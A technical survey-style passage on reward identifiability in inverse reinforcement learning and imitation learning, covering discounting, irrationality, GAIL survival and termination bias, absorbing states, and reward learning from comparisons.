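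The result on discounting is more alarming. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where a small distance guarantees that optimising one reward does little damage by the standards of the other. If the observer's discount factor γ is wrong at all, their theorem rules out any guarantee that the distance between the inferred and true rewards is below 0.5. The theorem assumes that actions affect the next state in at least one state and that potential shaping doesn't affect the behaviour, and the proof relies on the second assumption. Shaping that leaves behaviour unchanged at one discount factor can change it at another, so an observer who cannot rule out very large shaping may infer almost any reward.

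A known exit payoff removes that freedom, and the theorem does not cover this case. If the demonstrator can quit in every state, the quit rates determine every V independently of γ. An error of Δγ then changes each inferred reward by −Δγ times the expected value of the next state. In the one-state example, mistaking a γ of 0.90 for 0.91 changes the inferred reward by only about 0.05. The error in the reward is proportional to the error in γ, but it can still reverse the reward's sign.

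Experimental results also look less bleak than the worst case. In work cited by Skalse and Abate, Chan, Critch and Dragan found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. In other work they cite, Freedman, Shah and Dragan found that a wrong list of the demonstrator's options, the mistake in the example of the cleaner's two floors, can sometimes be catastrophic.

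### Impatience that changes over time

All the calculations so far assume exponential discounting, in which each step of delay reduces a reward by the same factor. Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. It gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k sets how impatient the person is, so preferences can change as a reward comes closer.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* illustrates this with a gym. Buying a membership gives −1, exercising gives −16, and enjoying the benefits gives 30. Going home gives 0 and ends the episode at any point. With k = 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it beats going home. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and it would rather go home. The paper defines three types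 of agent:

- a resolute agent keeps to its first plan, so it buys the membership and exercises;
- a naive agent plans afresh at each step without foreseeing its change of mind, so it buys the membership and goes home;
- a sophisticated agent foresees the change and goes home straight away.

An observer who assumes exponential discounting and perfect rationality will misjudge the naive agent. The agent could have gone home immediately for a reward of 0, but it bought a membership first and then went home for 0. The observer must conclude that buying the membership had a reward of at least 0, when its true reward was −1.

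The paper's theorems cover softmax versions of these agents in tasks where every policy ends within a fixed number of steps. The behaviour of the naive and sophisticated agents determines the reward up to a modified form of potential shaping. This leaves enough ambiguity that some reward fits the demonstrations perfectly but gives different behaviour under another discount function, provided that the agent can influence which state it reaches next and the two discount functions weight the next step differently. The paper leaves open what happens when the observer assumes the wrong discount function, and its limit on episode length excludes the one-state task.

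An example shows how much that mistake can distort the inferred level. Suppose a naive agent discounts by γ = 0.9 per step and also halves the weight of everything after the current step. It receives −20 for leaving (K = −20) and −5 for each step it stays. Quitting now is worth −20, while staying once and quitting at the next step seems to be worth −5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × (−20) = −14, so the agent stays. It reasons the same way at every step and never leaves. An observer who assumes exponential discounting concludes from the stay-or-quit rule that the reward per step is at least −2, when it is actually −5. The agent would keep postponing its exit at any reward per step above −11.

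### Preferences or irrationality?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer cannot infer both a demonstrator's biases and its reward from the same behaviour without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy and so contains all of the person's biases. In their setup, the observer knows the environment and the person's policy perfectly, and looks for a reward and planner that together produce that policy.

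Their first theorem is that every reward can be paired with some planner that produces the observed policy. The proof simply uses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns that policy. The theorem applies directly to the reward's level. Suppose that out of habit a demonstrator acts as though each further step were worth b more than it is. Even if we know that K is exactly 0, a quit rate of 1% then determines only that r + b = 0.45. The reward might be 0.45 with no bias, or −0.55 with a bias of 1.

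One might hope to exclude strange planners by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann formalise simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. They identify three degenerate pairs:

- a planner that ignores the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that maximises the immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else;
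- a planner that minimises the immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

Any planner and reward that together explain the behaviour can be used to compute the policy, and a short program can build each degenerate pair from the policy. The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest explanation. By a similar argument, the opposite planner with the opposite reward explains the behaviour too, and is about as simple as the original pair. In the one-state task with K = 0, the opposite of a demonstrator with a reward of +0.45 per step is one with a reward of −0.45 per step that systematically pursues what it dislikes, so simplicity does not determine even the sign of the level.

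These results assume a programming language in which operations such as taking a maximum or reversing a sign are short. One could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character, and what makes a language reasonable is an open problem. Armstrong and Mindermann also need the true explanation to be more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue for this without proving it, on the grounds that people's biases take many numbers to describe, people disagree about what is rational, and nobody has found a simple method for separating bias from rationality. This argument is persuasive about human psychology as a whole, but less so about a narrow task in which only one or two biases matter.

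They treat the older ambiguities, including an added constant, as unproblematic on the grounds that these don't change which behaviour is optimal. But an added constant can change it when the demonstrator can end the episode. The habit of staying is an example of irrationality that can prevent an observer from inferring this constant, even if the observer knows K and γ.

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that inferring rewards is hopeless. People often agree about one another's preferences and lapses, so they must share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone. An observer also needs such normative assumptions about which rewards are plausible and what counts as approximately rational.

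### Learning the demonstrator's biases

One kind of normative assumption is a short list of possible biases. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, infer people's preferences together with biases such as hyperbolic discounting. This can work when a bias produces behaviour that no reward would produce. A constant habit of staying does not, because it makes the demonstrator act in every environment just like an unbiased one with a higher reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the demonstrator acts like an unbiased one with some nearby reward, and shows that the learned reward then transfers to new environments about as well as the demonstrator itself. That is enough for imitating the demonstrator, but the inferred level would include the bias.

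*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) instead learns the relation between behaviour and reward from examples. The impossibility result does not apply here because the examples add information about rewards that does not come from behaviour. The paper follows work by Shah and colleagues, who learned the model of behaviour and the reward in two separate steps and, according to Skalse and Abate, met significant practical difficulties.

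To learn about the level this way, an observer needs examples in which the level is known. Suppose a researcher could set the reward per step to r = 0.45 and the exit payoff to K = 0, in the model's units. If a participant then quits at 0.1% of steps instead of the predicted 1%, the one-state formula gives an apparent reward of 0.69, which suggests a bias of 0.24 towards staying. The researcher can subtract this bias from estimates for the same person in other tasks if it is the same there. But a habit measured with small payments in a laboratory may not be as strong in a job, and the researcher can't tell from the behaviour alone.

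The bias may also change with experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for learning a person's suboptimality assume a fixed policy. A new employee may stay through several bad months because she does not yet know how bad the job is, and leave once she finds out. An observer who assumes she knew from the start will infer too high a reward for those months.

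## What happens when imitation-learning programs mishandle the end of an episode?

Some imitation-learning programs prolong every episode and others cut every episode short, whatever the demonstrations showed, because of a bias their designers built in by accident. The bias arises when the formula for the learned reward can produce only positive or only negative values and the program assigns a value of zero to everything after the episode ends.

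### How a classifier becomes a reward

Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) in 2016. GAIL alternates between training a classifier and training the learner. The classifier takes a single state-action pair and outputs D(s, a), the estimated probability that the pair came from the expert rather than the learner. (Some papers define D the other way round.) The learner trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward that rises with D.

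If a pair makes up a share e of the expert's steps and a share l of the learner's, the best possible classifier outputs D = e/(e + l). Where the two behave alike, D is 0.5. Researchers have used several formulas to turn D into a reward:

| Reward per step | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1−D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | always positive |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | always negative |
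| log D − log(1−D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | either |

The rewards have these signs because D is a probability, so D and 1−D both lie between 0 and 1 and their logarithms are negative. All three rewards rise with D and therefore rank single steps in the same order. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) point out in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* that if all episodes have the same length, maximising any of these rewards also reduces some measure of the difference between expert and learner.

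Problems arise when episodes can differ in length. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, noticed that GAIL and its relatives implicitly give a reward of zero after termination, because there are no more steps to classify and the sum of rewards stops. If the reward is positive, every further step adds to the return, and ending the episode is worthwhile only if the last step alone earns more than all the steps the learner gives up, whereas if the reward is negative, every further step lowers the return. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call the resulting tendency to prolong episodes survival bias and the tendency to end them early termination bias.

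### A loop that beats the expert

Kostrikov and colleagues demonstrate survival bias with three states: a start s₁, a middle state s₂ and a goal g, where the episode ends. The expert goes from s₁ to s₂ and then to g. The learner can also step back from s₂ to s₁. Suppose it does so once before finishing, and call the rewards for the possible steps r₁₂, r₂₁ and r₂g. The expert never steps back, so a well-trained classifier with the reward −log(1−D) makes r₂₁ close to zero. The returns are then

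- r₁₂ + γr₂g for the expert's path;
- r₁₂ + γ²r₁₂ + γ³r₂g for the path with the loop.

The expert's path has the higher return only if

r₁₂ < r₂g(1−γ²)/γ.

At γ = 0.99 the factor (1−γ²)/γ is 0.0199/0.99, or about 0.02, so the expert's path has the higher return only if the first step's reward is less than about a fiftieth of the last step's. The step from s₁ to s₂ makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the learner's, so D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69. The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the learner's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is 1.10. The first reward is far more than a fiftieth of the second, so the learner's looping path returns more than the expert's path, 2.44 compared with 1.78. (Kostrikov and colleagues give the rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, using base-10 logarithms.) With these rewards, the expert's path would have the higher return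 only if γ were below about 0.73.

The classifier corrects this only weakly. As the learner loops more often, steps to the goal become rarer in its behaviour, so their reward rises, but slowly. The following calculation is not in the paper. If the learner loops n times before finishing, the reward for the last step is log(n + 2). At γ = 0.99, another loop gives a higher return than finishing as long as that reward is below about 34.5. An episode of 1,000 steps has room for 499 loops, which raise the reward for finishing only to 6.2.

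### Good scores without demonstrations

Survival bias does no visible harm in a task that is largely about surviving. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot should hop forward, and the episode ends when it falls. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the classifier's output at 0.5 for every step, so the robot received a reward of 0.69 per step however it moved. Without using any demonstrations, the program reached a score of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's, and did better than behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's recorded actions by supervised learning. The robot could increase its total reward only by staying upright for longer, which is a large part of hopping.

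A high score on such a task is therefore poor evidence that the program has learned from the expert. The demonstrations do help, since GAIL with a trained classifier matches the expert on Hopper, but a program could get a third of that score from just the sign of the reward and the rule that falling ends the episode.

The same reward, −log(1−D), is a handicap in tasks where the learner should finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues built two such tasks with a simulated robot arm and three blocks on a table. In one, the arm had to reach a given block in as few frames as possible, and in the other it had to push one block next to another. With this reward and no special handling of the end of the episode, the learner failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations that people had recorded in virtual reality.

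### Learning a reward for being finished

Their repair changes the recordings. Whenever an episode terminates, whether the expert's or the learner's, the program appends a step into an absorbing state, which then repeats. An extra input is 1 in this state and 0 everywhere else, so the classifier can recognise it. The classifier judges the absorbing state like any other, and its output gives the state a reward rₐ. The value of ending the episode with action a_T in state s_T becomes

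r(s_T, a_T) + γrₐ/(1−γ).

This is the exit payoff K. Before the repair it consisted of the first term alone.

The three-state example shows why this works. Suppose the learner already behaves like the expert, so that D is 0.5 for each of the expert's steps and for the absorbing state. The reward for each is then 0.69. A learner that steps back from s₂ to s₁ receives almost no reward for that step, and it gains nothing by postponing the end, because the absorbing state gives the same reward as an expert step. Every reward still contains the positive constant, but the learner now receives it after the end too, so it cancels as it does in an endless task.

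With this change, the arm quickly learned both tasks from the same kind of noisy human demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues also tried entering the value of the absorbing state directly, as the sum γrₐ/(1−γ), instead of letting the algorithm build it up step by step, but this was much less stable in practice.

They found that a reward function that can be positive or negative also needs the repair. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Justin Fu and colleagues introduced, uses such a reward, log D − log(1−D), where D is the classifier's output. Early in training, the classifier can easily tell a clumsy learner from the expert, so D is low for most of what the learner does and its rewards are mostly negative. The learner can avoid further negative rewards by ending the episode, and it often does so before it has learned to imitate anything.

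### Is a reward of either sign enough?

Jena and colleagues are more optimistic about such rewards, which they call neutral. They consider a perfect classifier and a learner one step from the goal. If the expert's action earns R and any other action earns 0, finishing earns R. Alternating forever between a wrong move and the right move that undoes it earns γR/(1−γ²), which is at least R once γ reaches 0.618 and is about 50R at γ = 0.99. If a wrong move earns −R instead, alternating earns −R/(1+γ), which is negative for every γ, so the learner finishes. The learner also has no reason to fail early, because the action that ends the episode wrongly earns −R where the right one would have earned R.

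The argument assumes that one right move undoes one wrong move. If a wrong move instead sends the learner two places back along the expert's route, the learner loses R once and gains R twice on each circuit. At γ = 0.99, circling forever then gives a discounted return of about 33R. The argument also applies only to a learner that already knows the expert's moves, so it does not address the objection about early training.

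The experiments used five small grid worlds. In the first two, the episode ends only when the agent reaches its goal, and in the second the goal is behind a locked door. In the other three, the episode can also end in failure. This happens in one world when the agent opens any of three wrong doors, in another when it opens a blue door without having opened a red one, and in the last when it touches lava. The table gives success rates over 60 test episodes. "Untrained" means the classifier's output stayed at 0.5.

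| Reward | Empty room | Key and door | Four doors | Red, then blue | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Positive, untrained | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Negative, untrained | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned absorbing-state reward | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Either sign | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

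The agent with a negative reward and an untrained classifier solved the empty room every time, again without using any demonstrations. It did much worse where it could end an episode more quickly than by doing the task.

The absorbing-state method did badly in the room with four doors, which Jena and colleagues attribute to success and failure leading to the same absorbing state. With a reward of 0.69 per step and γ = 0.99, reaching that state is worth about 69, whichever door the agent opened. The reward for the last step still distinguishes the right door from a wrong one, but it can be small compared with 69. The experiment doesn't fully test the original method, because they paired it with a different learning algorithm.

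Jena and colleagues did not test any task in which the aim is to survive. Wang and Li (2021) tested such tasks in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* and got nearly the opposite ranking. On a scale where 1 is about expert level, GAIL with the reward that can take either sign scored between −0.01 and 0.02 on Hopper and on two walking robots, Ant and Walker2d. With the reward −log(1−D), it scored between 1.0 and 1.1. On HalfCheetah and Reacher, whose episodes always run to the time limit, all eight reward formulas in the study scored between 0.88 and 1.11. The choice of formula therefore mattered much more on the tasks where the learner could affect the length of the episode.

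Performance depends on more than the reward's sign. Wang and Li also tried the reward e^D, which is never below 1, and it failed on Ant, perhaps because it gives such high rewards for bad steps. The learning algorithm matters too. On BipedalWalker, another walking task, the reward that can take either sign did poorly with the algorithm PPO and very well with TD3. This would make sense if the bias arises early in training, since a learner that gets past that stage can start to collect positive rewards.

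### Tests that expose the bias

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) turned the three-state example into two diagnostic tests. In both, the agent moves back and forth between two states and can leave the second for a third, which ends the episode. Otherwise the episode ends after ten steps. In EarlyTerm+ every step gives +1, so the expert stays for all ten steps. In EarlyTerm− every step gives −1, so the expert leaves as soon as it can. The learner sees the expert's behaviour but not these rewards.

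Freire and colleagues ran three implementations of GAIL, 15 times each. Two of them, from open-source libraries, matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third, written by Justin Fu, did the reverse. A researcher who used only one of the two tests would have concluded that some of these implementations worked perfectly and others failed. A program that learns from comparisons ranged from random to expert level on both tests, because it ignored early endings.

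Lunar Lander, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags, is a more realistic example. In *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2020) gave GAIL ten human demonstrations and varied only the rules for ending an episode. Normally an episode ends when the craft crashes, flies out of view or lands. Under these rules, GAIL with a positive reward scored 258, slightly above the human's 254. When only landing ended an episode, the score fell to −7, because landing now stopped the learner from collecting more reward and crashing did not. Adding a learned absorbing-state reward raised the score to 110. Much of what GAIL seemed to have learned from the human in the normal game had evidently come from the rule that crashing ends the episode.

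In another variant, episodes ended only at the time limit. GAIL landed from some starting positions and hovered at the landing site from others. Two versions of GAIL scored 170 and −69. Wang and colleagues describe the hovering as survival bias, but this can't be the whole explanation, because all episodes in this variant are equally long and a positive constant in the reward therefore favours neither hovering nor landing. They also found that the learned reward for switching off the engines on the ground was only slightly higher than for other actions, which explains the hovering better. The demonstrations may also contain few steps after touchdown, in which case a craft that rests on the ground for hundreds of steps looks unlike the expert's.

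The largest study supports the general diagnosis. Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks, five of which have episodes that last longer when the agent does well. On those five, without an absorbing state, −log(1−D) did much better than the other rewards, but adding an absorbing state removed its advantage. They concluded that the sign of the reward, more than imitation of the expert, had driven much of the learning. Even with an absorbing state, the choice of formula still mattered for other reasons. The AIRL reward did best with demonstrations from trained programs, and −log(1−D) with those from people.

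### A software error, or a limit of the evidence?

The programs failed because their formulas fixed in advance whether a step was good or bad. These failures don't show that the demonstrations lacked the necessary information. In the EarlyTerm tests, we can see whether the expert stays or leaves. If we know that leaving is worth zero, we can also infer from this choice whether a step is good or bad.

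Behaviour determines only the difference r − (1−γ)K, so a programmer can fix either the reward per step, r, or the exit payoff, K, by convention, as long as the other can vary. Unrepaired GAIL restricts both by forcing r to be positive and counting no reward after the last step, so the difference almost always comes out positive, whatever the expert did. Letting K vary solves the problem, but adding demonstrations does not, as the 600 recordings for the robot arm showed.

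Kostrikov and colleagues' repair makes the learner stop when the expert would, but it doesn't find the reward level either. Once the learner imitates the expert perfectly, D is 0.5 throughout, so every step has a reward of 0.69, and so does every step after the episode ends. This is true whether the expert enjoyed the work or hated it but had no better alternative. If the programmer had chosen log D instead, all these rewards would be −0.69 and the behaviour would be the same. Kostrikov and colleagues note that the rewards GAIL learns might not correspond to a true reward.

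### The same mistake in newer methods

Some later programs, such as IQ-Learn (Divyansh Garg and colleagues, 2021), learn the action values Q directly and derive a reward from them. IQ-Learn also assumes that absorbing states have a value of zero. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a task in which a point must reach a green area in the middle of a field, and touching a red area ends the episode. The expert never touches the red area. The IQ-Learn agent did not reach the green area consistently, because the program did not sufficiently penalise ending the episode.

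The LS-IQ method aims for one fixed reward on the expert's steps and a lower one on the learner's. In one experiment these were 2 and −2, with γ = 0.99, so an absorbing state had a known value of 2/(1−0.99) = 200 if the expert entered it and −200 if the learner did. Kostrikov and colleagues, whose rewards kept changing as the classifier learned, had found it unstable to use such values directly. It works with fixed rewards, and LS-IQ also clips its value estimates to the range from −200 to 200.

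Al-Hafez and colleagues then switched off this treatment of absorbing states while training a simulated humanoid, whose episodes end when it falls. The average value of episode-ending steps was between −2 and −6 instead of about −200. Some training runs still succeeded. In those that failed, the estimated value of ordinary steps was close to or below that of falling, so the agent had little incentive to stay upright. *RAPID* (2025) adopts LS-IQ, including its handling of absorbing states, for drones that navigate by camera at high speed.

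### Making every episode equally long

A blunter remedy is to make every episode the same length. If an agent finishes or fails early, the episode continues until a fixed time, so adding a constant to the reward at each step changes the total by the same amount whatever the agent does. The documentation for *imitation*, an open-source library of imitation-learning programs, strongly recommends testing only on fixed-length tasks. By default, the library stops with an error if a user tries to use a variable-length task to train GAIL, AIRL or a program that learns from human comparisons. Behavioural cloning is exempt because it copies single actions and never adds up rewards.

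The library's developers don't want programs to learn about the reward from the termination rule, which someone designed by hand knowing what counts as success or failure. In CartPole, a standard pole-balancing task, the episode ends when the pole falls, so a program needs to learn only one bit of information, that the reward is positive. According to the documentation, absorbing states don't prevent this leak and only let all programs exploit it equally. The developers accept some exceptions, such as a robot that must solve a Rubik's cube in episodes that end when the robot falls over. Knowing not to fall over helps little with the cube, but they think researchers should still disclose the rule.

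This remedy makes it harder to infer the reward level because it removes the expert's decision to stop. If the expert can still choose to enter a "finished" state and wait there, an observer can learn from that choice only how a step compares with waiting.

Practice still varies. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) still presents −log(1−D) as GAIL's reward. It describes capping the reward to keep training stable, since it grows without limit as D approaches 1, but a capped reward is still positive at every step. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), Chirra, Teoh and colleagues used fixed episodes of 1,000 steps for simulated robots. They did not fix episode lengths for MinAtar, a set of simplified arcade games, because doing so made performance significantly worse. The AIRL reward and log D did poorly in these games. They think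 these rewards were mostly negative and taught the agents to end their games early.

Their main experiment used a language model to propose and combine reward formulas, and tested about 200 candidates on a version of Space Invaders. The winner, written in terms of x = log D − log(1−D), is

0.5 × sigmoid(x) × (tanh(x) + 1),

which always lies between 0 and 1. It beat the older formulas on the other games and, by a smaller margin, on most measures for the robots. Chirra and colleagues attribute this to a cleaner signal. At x = −2, which is typical of nearly random behaviour, the new formula pays about 0.002 and −log(1−D) pays 0.13. Their robot results suggest that the signal really is better, since episode length is fixed there. But the search took place in a game that ends when the player dies, where any reward that is never negative has an advantage. A task in which the agent should finish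 quickly would show how much of the improvement depends on the sign, and their benchmark does not include one.

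## Can comparisons between behaviours fix the reward level?

People can often judge a task that they can't demonstrate. Most people couldn't steer a simulated robot through a backflip, but they can watch two attempts and pick the better one. Comparison-based reward learning infers a reward from such choices. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised it in 2017, and companies have since used it to train chatbots. It lets a researcher ask people about stopping directly instead of waiting for a demonstrator to quit. Whether the answers reveal the reward level depends on which behaviours people compare and what they have in mind when they choose.

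### Why a constant cancels

A researcher usually cuts recordings of an agent into short clips and shows people two at a time. The usual model assumes that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards, but make mistakes:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B))),

where R_A and R_B are the sums for the two clips. This is the softmax formula for two options at a temperature of 1. A program then looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable.

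Suppose clip A has rewards of 2, −1 and 1, and clip B has rewards of 0, 1 and 0. The sums are 2 and 1, so people should choose A about 73% of the time. Adding 5 to every step makes the sums 17 and 16, and the prediction is still 73%. If all clips have the same length, a constant shift never changes any prediction, so more comparisons don't help fix the reward level. Now suppose the episode in B ends after two steps, with rewards of 0 and 1. With the original rewards, the prediction is again 73%, but after the shift the sums are 17 and 11, and people should choose A more than 99% of the time.

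Knox and colleagues use this cancellation to prove that the summed-reward model is not identifiable in variable-length tasks. In such a task, a constant shift in reward can change the best behaviour, as in the grid world where the agent comes to avoid its goal, but it doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length. The program therefore can't determine which policies are optimal, even from unlimited such comparisons. That may be why researchers often force episodes to a fixed length before they learn from comparisons.

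A program must still output some level. Some designers normalise the learned rewards, some squash them into a fixed range, and some penalise large weights. Knox and colleagues complain that the papers using these methods don't discuss what the methods assume about the person's aims. For instance, if a program normalises rewards to an average of zero, an average step is worth exactly as much as the time after the episode ends, when the reward is usually set to zero, regardless of how the person values that step.

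### Clips of different lengths

Comparisons can fix the reward exactly if people compare fragments of every length, including length zero. Skalse and colleagues prove this with a simple construction. Let a person choose between a single step with reward r and an empty clip, whose sum is 0. If p is the probability of choosing the step, then

r = log(p/(1−p)).

If a person picks the step 61% of the time, then r = 0.45. We can ask the same question about every possible transition, so only the rewards of impossible transitions remain unknown.

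An observer learns less from comparing whole episodes. The comparisons show how much more or less each episode is worth than a reference episode, but not what the reference is worth. Skalse and colleagues show that these comparisons can't rule out potential shaping if the potential is the same in every starting state, and that the rewards of unreachable transitions also stay unknown. So the observer again can't detect an extra c on every ordinary step if the reward for ending rises by c/(1−γ).

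The one-state task shows the difference. Let γ = 0.9, and let three people have different rewards r for staying and K for quitting, with nothing to follow after they quit. The table gives the share of answers that favour the first option, if people judge by discounted sums. (These are calculations from the model and not published results.)

| Question | r = 0.45, K = 0 | r = −0.05, K = −5 | r = 1.45, K = 1 |
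|---|---|---|---|
| Stay once and then quit, or quit at once? | 61% | 61% | 79% |
| One step of staying, or one step of quitting? | 61% | 99% | 61% |
| One step of staying, or an empty clip? | 61% | 49% | 81% |

The first question compares whole episodes and can't separate the first two people, who also quit at the same rate. The second question compares clips of equal length and can't separate the first person from the third, whose two rewards are each 1 higher than the first person's. The empty clip separates all three people. The first two questions together also separate them, since one reveals r − 0.1K and the other reveals r − K. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if each of two sources of data resolves something that the other doesn't, the two together leave less ambiguity than either alone.

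It is less clear that anyone can answer a question about an empty clip. Someone choosing between a minute of a robot tidying a room and nothing has to decide what "nothing" means, because the robot might stand idle or do something useful elsewhere. The theorem assigns the empty clip a value of zero, so the answers fix the reward level relative to whatever the person imagined, much as quitting fixes it relative to the exit payoff.

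### What the mistakes have to look like

As with a softmax demonstrator, only the mistakes reveal how large a reward is, so the formula for r holds only if the mistakes are exactly the kind assumed. Skalse and colleagues show that flawless comparisons of fragments still reveal each reward's sign and the order of the rewards, but in some tasks nothing more. From the sign, we could tell whether a step is better than nothing, which is a large part of what we want to know.

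The theorem also assumes unlimited data. The second person in the table prefers the empty clip only 51% of the time, and it takes roughly 6,000 answers to distinguish that from a coin toss. About 80 answers are enough for the first person's 61%. A slight habit of favouring any clip in which something happens would outweigh the second person's weak preference, and the program would count the habit as reward.

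Comparisons can also fail to fix the reward level when outcomes depend on chance. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a gamble gives a reward of 11 or −10 with equal probability, and a safe option gives 0. A person who judges by results without error prefers the win to the safe option and the safe option to the loss. They would give the same answers if the win gave only 9, although the gamble would then be worse than the safe option on average. In a simulation with 3,000 comparisons per task, a safe exit gave 50 and a risky one gave 1,000 or −50 with equal probability. The simulated judges made mistakes of the assumed kind, but the program that learned from their summed-reward comparisons did well in none of ten tasks. It probably failed because judges make practically no mistakes when rewards are that far apart.

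### Regret instead of sums

Knox and colleagues doubt that people add up rewards at all. In the grid world where every step has a reward of −1, a clip of two steps towards the goal and a clip of two steps away from it both sum to −2. The usual model therefore predicts that viewers will choose each clip half the time, but most would surely prefer the first.

In their alternative model, people judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far the agent fell short of the best possible decisions. A single step has regret

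V*(s) − Q*(s, a),

where V* and Q* are the values for an agent that acts perfectly from then on, and the regret of a clip is the sum over its steps. The clip that heads for the goal has a regret of 0. The other has a regret of 4, because the agent wastes two steps and needs two more to get back. With the same kind of mistakes as before, people should prefer the first clip 98% of the time. If the moves involve no chance, the regret of a clip is also V* at its start, minus the rewards collected, minus V* at its end. The regret model therefore takes account of where a clip starts and finishes, which the summed-reward model ignores.

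Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons based on regret identify the optimal policies. A clip has zero regret if every action in it is optimal, and positive regret otherwise. Given all possible comparisons, the observer can therefore rank the clips, with those made up entirely of optimal actions at the top. Together, these top clips contain every optimal action in every state. Any reward that reproduces the comparisons must put the same clips at the top, so it has the same optimal policies. The proof doesn't assume a particular pattern of mistakes, only that the clip with less regret wins more than half the time and that clips with equal regret each win half the time. A constant shift in the reward that made it best to avoid the goal would change which clips rank highest, so the observer could detect it from the comparisons.

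But "identifiable" here means only that the observer recovers the right behaviour. With logistic mistakes, the observer can infer the regret of every action from the comparisons, and by a lemma of Skalse and colleagues those regrets determine the reward up to redistribution and potential shaping. A softmax policy leaves the same ambiguity. For each of the first two people in the table, staying forever is worth 4.5 more than quitting, so both would prefer a clip of staying to a clip of quitting about 99% of the time. We learn from regret-based comparisons how a step compares with the exit, which we could also have learned by watching these people choose.

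### The delivery game

To see which model fits real people, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online to play their delivery game, in which a van must reach its destination without hitting a sheep. The instructions expressed rewards in dollars. After practising driving the van, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips. Knox and colleagues excluded 93 of the 143 participants because they did badly in a test of the rules or preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep. That left 50 people and 1,812 comparisons.

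The researchers knew the true rewards, so they could check how well each model predicted people's answers. They scored each model by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to those answers, on comparisons kept out of the fitting, so lower is better. A coin toss scores 0.693, the summed-reward model scored 0.620 and the regret model scored 0.573. The regret model did better, but neither model predicted people well. Their scores correspond to a typical probability for the person's answer of about 54% under the summed-reward model and 56% under the regret model. A more flexible model, with separate weights for the start of the clip, the rewards in it and its end, scored 0.548. In that model, the value of the final position counted almost as much as the rewards collected, and the value of the starting position about half as much.

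The models differed far more when a program learned the reward from the comparisons and an agent then acted on it. On the scale that Knox and colleagues use, random driving scores 0 and perfect driving 1. Their first set of 1,437 comparisons paired only clips with the same number of steps before the end of the episode. With these, the regret model scored 0.999 and the summed-reward model −12.7. A score that far below random suggests that the van kept driving and losing reward when it should have arrived.

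Knox and colleagues then collected comparisons in which the episode ended in only one of the two clips, and others in which it ended in both but at different times. To make the second kind, they took a clip that ended on its last step, cut off the first one or two steps, and filled the gap at the end with steps in the absorbing state, whose reward they fixed at zero. A choice between an earlier and a later ending shows whether an extra step on the road is good or bad. With all the data, the summed-reward model also learned to drive almost perfectly. When they removed only the pairs with different ending times, a few hundred at most, its score fell back to −12.7, while the regret model stayed at 0.999.

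With such pairs included, the gap between the models becomes modest. Both models led to near-optimal driving in 88 of 100 random variants of the game, with 3,000 simulated comparisons per variant. Only the regret model did so in 8 variants, and only the summed-reward model in 3.

The reward level that this repair recovers depends on assigning zero reward to the absorbing state. Knox and colleagues call the repair imperfect because people may not value the time after an episode at zero. If a finished delivery frees the van for another paid job, participants who take this into account will favour early endings more strongly, and the program will infer too low a reward for driving.

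### Mistaking regret for reward

Many programs assume that people compare sums of reward, although their answers may be closer to regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that, if so, such a program learns an estimate of the optimal advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is regret with its sign reversed. Using the exact advantage as a reward would do no harm, because the best action in every state gives 0 and all others give less, so an agent can't do better than to take the best action every time.

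An estimated reward is riskier, because adding any constant to it doesn't change how well it fits comparisons between behaviours of equal length. As in imitation learning, a positive constant can cause survival bias and a negative one can cause termination bias.

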